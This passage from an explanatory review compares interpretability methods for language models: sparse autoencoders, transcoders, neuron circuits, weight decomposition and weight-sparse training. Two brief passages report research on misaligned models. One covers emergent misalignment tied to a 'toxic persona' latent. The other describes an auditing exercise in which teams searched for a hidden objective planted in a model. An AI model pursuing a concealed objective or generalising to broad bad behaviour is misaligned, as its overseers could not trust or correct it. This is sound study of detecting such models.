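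Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a judgement of sparse autoencoders. Some tests separate the two kinds of dictionary more clearly. Shi and colleagues report that dictionaries with random directions did worse when researchers edited a few latents to try to control the model's behaviour on a specific task.

### Putting the reconstruction back

The checks so far concern what a dictionary contains. To measure what it omits, researchers put the reconstruction back into the model, as Bricken and colleagues did with their one-layer model. They often report the *loss recovered*:

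(loss with activations set to zero − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with activations set to zero − original loss)

This score is 100% for a perfect reconstruction and 0% for one that does no better than replacing the residual stream with zeros. But setting the residual stream to zero erases everything the model has computed so far, so even a poor reconstruction gets a high score.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* instead measures how much training compute would produce a model with the same loss. When the reconstruction from a dictionary of 16 million latents replaced one layer's activations in GPT-4, the resulting loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same dictionary scored 98.2% on loss recovered.

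Both figures can be right because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. As an illustration, suppose a model has a loss of 2, zeroing its activations raises this to 12, and loss is proportional to compute^(−0.05):

| Equivalent compute | Loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.00 | 100% |
| 10% | 2.24 | 97.6% |
| 1% | 2.52 | 94.8% |
| 0.1% | 2.83 | 91.7% |

A dictionary that reduces the model's performance to that of one trained with a thousandth of the compute would still recover over 90% of the loss. The compute figure gives a better sense of scale, but calculating it requires knowing how loss changes with compute for that family of models. A compute figure of 10% for GPT-4 also doesn't mean that the dictionary captures only 10% of the model's features, because a small number of errors could cause much of the increase in loss.

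*Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) instead fine-tunes the model around a finished dictionary to reduce the damage. This can lower the loss, but the dictionary then describes a slightly different model.

### What the dictionary leaves out

If the missing part consisted only of rare features, larger dictionaries should eventually find them. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the errors of public dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a linear map to predict the error vector from the original activation.

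If a dictionary always missed the same few directions, the error would be the part of the activation that lies along them, and such a map would predict it perfectly. Depending on the dictionary, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the errors. Its predictions pointed in quite different directions from the activations, so it was doing more than correcting reconstructions that were too small.

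In the middle layers, the predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew, while the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant if the number of active latents stayed the same. Engels and colleagues suspect that the predictable part contains the features that larger dictionaries learn, and that the unpredictable part is mostly not made up of missing features. When they trained a new dictionary on each part, the one for the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its latents were slightly harder to describe.

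The unpredictable part of the error still affects the model's performance, because each part raised the loss roughly in proportion to its size. A better method of choosing latents reduced the total error by 3–5% but barely changed the unpredictable part. If the trend continues, larger dictionaries alone won't remove it. OpenAI's results suggest the same, since its formulas for how error falls with dictionary size fitted much better when they included a fixed amount of error that remains at any size.

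Researchers initially worried that these errors were unusually harmful. *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* reported that reconstructions changed GPT-2's predictions more than twice as much as random errors of the same size. According to Engels and colleagues, the difference disappeared when later studies used a more realistic comparison, moving the activation towards another real activation. The model seems to be more sensitive to changes that resemble real activations, whether or not they come from a dictionary.

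The remainder also limits explanations of particular behaviours. Marks and colleagues built diagrams of how latents work together in Pythia-70M, adding "error nodes" for the part of the activations that the dictionaries missed. Shi and colleagues note that removing these nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The interpretable latents therefore worked only alongside a part that nobody had interpreted.

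### Comparing dictionaries with simpler methods

A dictionary could fail some of these checks and still be useful, but several comparisons from 2025 found that simpler tools often did better. Korznikov and colleagues cite these comparisons as evidence of the method's limits.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers trained on latents with classifiers trained on the original activations. They chose conditions where latents seemed likely to help, such as few training examples, mislabelled examples, or test data unlike the training data. The classifiers trained on latents did better on some datasets, but adding them to the available methods brought no consistent improvement.

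Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoder latents could help detect harmful requests, including jailbreaks unlike those in the training data. Ordinary linear probes generalised better than probes that used latents. The team then made sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, covers detecting concepts and steering a model towards them. One of the best detection methods was also one of the simplest. It subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and uses the result as a direction. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Dictionaries weren't competitive on either task.

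Probes have a big advantage in these comparisons because they learn from labelled examples of the concept and can use the whole activation, including the part a dictionary omits. In the chess study, linear probes scored 0.98 on reconstructing the board, compared with 0.85 for the best dictionary. Given the probes' advantage, a dictionary's lower score doesn't show that its latents are wrong. But someone who already has a concept in mind, and examples of it, should usually try a probe first.

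Defenders of dictionaries reply that this is the wrong use for them. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. Nobody can collect labelled examples of a concept they haven't thought of, but a dictionary provides candidate concepts without needing any.

Some of the evidence for this reply concerns text more than models. HypotheSAEs, a method from several of the same researchers, uses dictionaries to suggest which properties of a text predict an outcome, such as whether people click on a headline. On real datasets, it produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as the comparison methods. But its dictionaries describe text embeddings, and a useful pattern in headlines needn't be a feature a language model uses.

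OpenAI's *Persona features control emergent misalignment* (2025) is closer to the question. The researchers studied models that began to behave badly in general after fine-tuning on narrow bad examples, such as incorrect advice. They looked for latents that had become more active and found one associated with a "toxic persona", a concept they hadn't specified in advance. Steering the original model along that latent's direction produced similar bad behaviour, and steering a misaligned model the other way reduced it.

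In an auditing exercise at Anthropic the same year, four teams tried to find an objective that other researchers had hidden in a model. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the one without that access failed. The successful teams' methods included dictionary latents, behavioural tests and searches of the training data, so the exercise shows that dictionaries can contribute to a discovery, but not that the teams needed them.

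## Choosing between neurons, dictionary features and weight components

Neurons are already part of the model, so they don't have to be searched for, and they stay the same from one study to the next. Dictionaries have to be trained, leave out part of the activations and vary with the random seed, but they may separate concepts that share neurons. Newer approaches divide up the weights instead, or train a model with so few weights that it doesn't need dividing. Much of the comparison depends on how many units each method needs to explain a behaviour and how closely those units match what the model computes.

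### Circuits made of neurons

A circuit is a small part of a model that produces a particular behaviour. Many researchers built circuits from dictionary latents because they expected circuits of neurons to be too large to read. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of circuit in Llama 3.1 8B, using subject–verb agreement. For example, the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". They estimated each neuron's contribution to this preference on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the neurons with the largest contributions and set the rest to their average values.

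A circuit's faithfulness is the share of the model's preference that remains when only the circuit is kept. Its completeness is the share that remains when only the circuit is removed, so lower is better. Suppose the whole model prefers "are" by 4 points, and ablating every neuron lowers this to 0. If the circuit alone gives 3.6 points, its faithfulness is 0.9. If the model without the circuit gives 0.2 points, the circuit's completeness is 0.05.

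Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP's output, where the contributions of all the neurons are mixed. Using the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller. This fits the earlier argument that neurons are more natural units than these coordinates.

RelP, a better way of estimating contributions, closed the remaining gap between neurons and latents. It holds parts of the nonlinear functions fixed so that the contributions add up properly. For example, if a gated neuron multiplies 2 by 3 to get 6, the usual gradient method credits each factor with 6, or 12 in total. RelP halves the credit to 3 each. With RelP, a circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control the model's choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

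The connections between the neurons are much harder to interpret. When Arora and colleagues also removed connections, they needed to keep about 100,000 of them to get above 80% faithfulness. These circuits also contain no attention heads, although attention has to carry information about the subject to the position of the verb.

In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues looked for the steps of a short chain of reasoning. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model can first get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. They traced 257 neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups, including one for Texas and one that promotes the names of capitals. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name other states' capitals. For most of 50 such questions, changing the activation of a single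 capital-promoting neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

This is good evidence that the model represents and uses the intermediate step. It is less clear how complete the explanation is, since it leaves out 234 of the 257 neurons. The researchers also chose how strongly to steer each group, and steering the group for the general concept of a state didn't change the top answer.

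### Finding groups without choosing a behaviour

Arora and colleagues started from behaviours they already had in mind. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) instead searched for groups of neurons that often work together. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on 10 million prompts and recorded the five most influential neurons in each layer at the last token. They then linked neurons that appeared together more often than by chance, and used a clustering algorithm to find groups of up to 128 neurons.

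Each group of neurons was tested on new prompts, within some or all of the layers it covers. A group passed only if removing it substantially changed the model's prediction and removing nearly all the other neurons in those layers preserved the prediction.

One group has six neurons in six layers and, after "an", promotes words that start with a vowel. The researchers measured how much the prediction changed, using KL divergence, which is 0 when two predictions are identical and grows as they differ. Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping only those six and four neurons that matter on a large share of prompts gave 0.053, although those layers have 86,016 neurons.

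Removing any one of the six neurons made almost no difference, because the others compensated. Someone who ablated them one at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them mattered. Other groups are less redundant. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

The groups explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of prompts, compared with about 3% for randomly shuffled groups. Only 3.3% of prompts had a group that explained at least 12 of the model's 32 layers. Most groups also do fairly simple things, with 42% completing common phrases and 20% making particular tokens less likely. Under 4% retrieve facts or calculate.

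Shilov and colleagues point out that their method could miss a group of neurons if the prompts contain too few examples or if the neurons act on earlier tokens, so the 10.3% is not an upper limit. But for most predictions, nobody has yet found a small group of neurons that is responsible.

### How a transcoder replaces a layer

An SAE rebuilds a layer's activations, but it doesn't describe how the layer computed them. A *transcoder* is a sparse dictionary that tries to do the layer's job. It reads the stream vector x that enters an MLP and predicts the vector y that the MLP adds to the stream:

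f_i = ReLU(e_i·x + β_i)

ŷ = b + Σ f_i d_i

Training minimises ‖y − ŷ‖² while keeping few latents active. The formulas resemble those of an SAE, but the input and target are different vectors.

Transcoders make it easier to trace a computation from layer to layer. A latent in one layer writes along its decoder vector d_i, and a latent in a later layer reads along its encoder vector e_j, so the dot product d_i·e_j gives the strength of the direct connection between them (ignoring attention and the rescaling of the residual stream). With SAEs, a researcher would still have to work out what the MLP neurons between the latents do. However, a transcoder could predict the right output while computing it differently from the MLP.

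### Transcoder latents that match neurons

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski asked how much transcoders add to the neurons they replace. To compare the two, they needed a single reading direction for each pole of a gated neuron. When the gate reading is large and positive, the neuron's activation is approximately

(g·x)(u·x) = [((g + u)·x)² − ((g − u)·x)²]/4

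The positive pole therefore responds most to inputs along g + u, and the negative pole to inputs along g − u. Shabalin and Piotrowski counted a latent as matching a neuron if its encoder direction had a high cosine similarity with the neuron's reading direction and its decoder direction had a high cosine similarity with the neuron's writing direction, typically above 0.7 for both.

In a study of 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, latents that match a neuron were a minority of the dictionary in late layers. They still typically accounted for about half of all latent activations or more, because they were active over ten times as often as the others. In the Gemma 3 family, the neuron-matching latents' share of late-layer activations rose from 58% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 83% in the 27-billion-parameter model.

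The matching latents were also much more stable. The researchers trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random seed. These percentages follow from their counts:

| Latents | Match a neuron | Matching latents that reappear | Other latents that reappear | Share of reappearing latents that match a neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 8,100 | 94% | 9% | 78% |
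| 256,000 | 14,200 | 89% | 3% | 62% |
| 1 million | 11,500 | 91% | 1% | 48% |

Almost all the neuron-matching latents reappear, and very few of the others do. But in the largest transcoder, about 11,500 latents reappeared without matching a neuron. These are only 1% of the dictionary but about half of the latents that reappeared, so the claim that *only* neuron-matching latents reappear is too strong.

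A further test compared how the MLP and the transcoder respond to small changes in their input. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3. The neuron-matching latents alone did equally well, while the rest scored about 0.05. The other latents therefore seem to add little, and even the full transcoder matches the layer's local behaviour rather poorly.

Neurons also replaced the layer well once their output was corrected. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest neuron activations and trained a linear map to correct the result. The model's predictions then stayed closer to the original model's than they did with transcoders, although the layer's output was less accurate. Without the linear map, neurons did worse on both measures.

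### What the matches leave unexplained

In early layers of Gemma 3 4B, almost no latent activations come from latents that match a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic, which fits Gurnee and colleagues' evidence of more superposition there. The number of matches also depends on how the transcoder is initialized. When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized a later layer's encoder along neuron directions, 92% of latents stayed fairly close to a neuron, compared with 11% after random initialization, and the transcoder reached the same loss faster. Training can evidently produce quite different sets of latents, so the scarcity of matches in early layers doesn't show that neurons are the wrong units there.

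Some of the unmatched latents respond to text that single neurons don't isolate. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers picked the latent and the neuron that best detected it. The example that activated the latent most strongly contained the phrase 76% of the time, while the neuron's top example almost never did. In another case, Gemma 3 4B used three polysemantic neurons to translate the Russian word for "red", and a transcoder combined neurons into cleaner latents for the colour.

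These latents could be recovering features that the model spreads over several neurons, as with "social security" in Gurnee and colleagues' study. They could also be convenient descriptions of the text that play no part in the model's computation. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model represents such features. Their main results come from dense models and may not carry over to mixture-of-experts models, whose many extra neurons could represent narrower things. In one such model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, the best neuron's strongest example contained the phrase in 20% of cases.

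### Separating named concepts

A different comparison starts from concepts that people have labelled. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measured how differently a unit responds to texts about different subjects. For k concepts, let P_i be the distribution of the unit's activations on concept i, and let M be the average of these distributions. The separability score is

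D = √[(H(M) − average of H(P_i)) / log₂ k]

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The score is 0 if the unit responds identically to every concept and 1 if its activation always reveals which concept is present. As a simplified example, suppose a unit is either on or off. If it is on for 90% of sports texts and 10% of business texts, the score is √(1 − 0.47), or about 0.73. If the figures are 60% and 40%, it is only 0.17.

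On Gemma 2 2B, features from a dictionary of 65,000 latents scored higher than the model's own units on all five datasets. The average score rose from 0.37 to 0.71 for news topics and from 0.32 to 0.45 for emotions. A dictionary of 16,000 latents scored between the two.

However, the "neurons" in this study are coordinates of the hidden state rather than MLP neurons. The result shows that latents separate concepts better than nearly arbitrary coordinates, which few people would dispute. It doesn't show whether latents are better than the neurons Arora and colleagues used.

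The score also favours rare latents, because any unit that is active for only one of the concepts gets the maximum, even if it is active on only a single text. A unit with four different activation levels for four unrelated subjects could also score close to 1, although most people would call it polysemantic.

The researchers also tested whether separability helps in removing a concept from the model. Their method reduces each activation according to how likely it is to have come from the target concept. On Gemma, this method was more selective with latents than with coordinates in 38 of 40 comparisons. Setting the relevant units to zero instead worked better with latents in only 19 of 40.

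The side effects depended on the model. On a version of Llama 8B trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, using latents raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 1.3 to 7.1, while using coordinates raised it by less than 0.3. The latents were usually more selective on this model too, but they harmed its general performance much more.

### Splitting the weights

Neurons and latents describe the values that pass through a model. *Parameter decomposition* splits the weights that compute those values. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

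W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ

Each piece reads the input along one direction, V_c, and writes along another, U_c. Suppose a matrix turns (1, 0) into (2, 0) and (0, 1) into (1, 1). One piece can read the first number and write (2, 0), while another reads the second number and writes (1, 1). On the input (1, 0), removing the second piece doesn't change the output. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can in principle handle superposition.

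Many other splits add up to the same matrix. Training looks for one in which few pieces matter on any given input:

1. A small network predicts each piece's importance on the input, g, between 0 and 1.
2. The method multiplies the piece by a random number between g and 1. It may keep, weaken or remove a piece with g = 0, but it has to keep a piece with g = 1.
3. Training penalises any change in the model's output, and also penalises high values of g.

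The random numbers make this stricter than removing all the unimportant pieces at once. If one piece adds 5 to a result and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the result unchanged, but removing only one changes it. Both pieces therefore count as important.

They also discourage splitting. Suppose a decomposition replaces a "dog" piece with separate "poodle" and "beagle" pieces that each do everything the "dog" piece did. On a poodle, only the "poodle" piece would count as important, but the "beagle" piece would often stay on by chance, making the output too large.

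The 2025 method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor that handles a real but small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The new method uses both random numbers and numbers chosen to do as much damage as possible. About 10,000 weight components remained in use, and an average of 205 mattered on each token.

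To test for splitting, the researchers varied the method's capacity from half to four times its original size. The number of pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count), while the number of latents in transcoders grew almost in proportion to their size. This is an advantage over dictionaries, but someone still has to choose how finely to divide the model, because the method includes a penalty that favors breaking up frequently used pieces, and the strength of that penalty has to be set. Some pieces also served two unrelated computations, depending on whether their reading was positive or negative, much like the two poles of a gated neuron.

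The decomposition is still far from exact. Keeping only the important pieces raised the model's loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off. The original model reached a similar loss after 8–12% of its training. Removing some combinations of the supposedly unimportant pieces also harms the model. A short search for harmful combinations gave a KL divergence of 0.83, and a search eight times as long raised it to 25.

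The method preserved more of the model's performance than transcoders trained in the usual way did with the same number of active units. That advantage disappeared when the researchers trained both on the same objectives, although the transcoders then tended to do well only on the objective they were trained on.

Weight components offer the clearest gain in attention, which MLP neurons and transcoders don't cover. Several attention heads in the small model attend to the previous token. Bushnaq and colleagues traced much of this behaviour in one layer to a single pair of components that spans the heads. Removing one of the pair sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any other component of the same matrix had little effect. Someone studying the heads one at a time could easily miss what they share.

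### Training with few weights

Another option is to train a model that needs no decomposition afterwards. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron has only a few connections, which makes training less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

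The OpenAI researchers then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss.

One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another takes a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The circuit has nine connections. Its main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so someone might be able to trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

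Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Predicting a failure that nobody had looked for is a demanding test, and few explanations of neurons or latents have passed one like it.

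A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

The method requires too much computation to use on large models. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as ordinary ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Circuits for harder tasks still contained some polysemantic neurons.

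To explain an existing model, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside it, with learned maps between the two sets of activations. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark and mapped that change to the existing model, the existing model became much more likely to produce the other mark. But these maps work much like sparse autoencoders, so they again raise the question of whether a learned translation matches what the existing model does.

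### Matching the unit to the question

The right unit depends on how strong a claim it needs to support. Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature by strength, from saying that it is present in the activations to explaining the network's computation. Monitoring a known property requires only a weak claim, so a probe is usually enough. Tracing a computation requires evidence that changing a unit changes the result in the expected way.

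| Unit | Questions it suits | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Direction learned from labelled examples (a probe) | Is a known property present in this text? | Needs examples, and doesn't show that the model uses the property |
| Single neurons | What does this part of a late layer respond to and promote? | Rare phrases, weak activations and many early neurons |
| Groups of neurons | Which neurons does this behaviour depend on? | Leave out attention, and cover a minority of predictions so far |
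| SAE latents | Which concepts might be present that nobody thought to look for? | Vary with dictionary size and seed, and need separate tests of whether the model uses them |
| Transcoder latents | How might one MLP layer feed another, and where do narrow concepts enter? | Latents that match no neuron are mostly unstable and fit the layer poorly |
| Weight components | How do the weights carry out a computation, including across attention heads? | The largest model decomposed here has 67 million parameters |
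| Weight-sparse models | What complete algorithm can a model learn for a simple task? | Very expensive, and an existing model may work differently |
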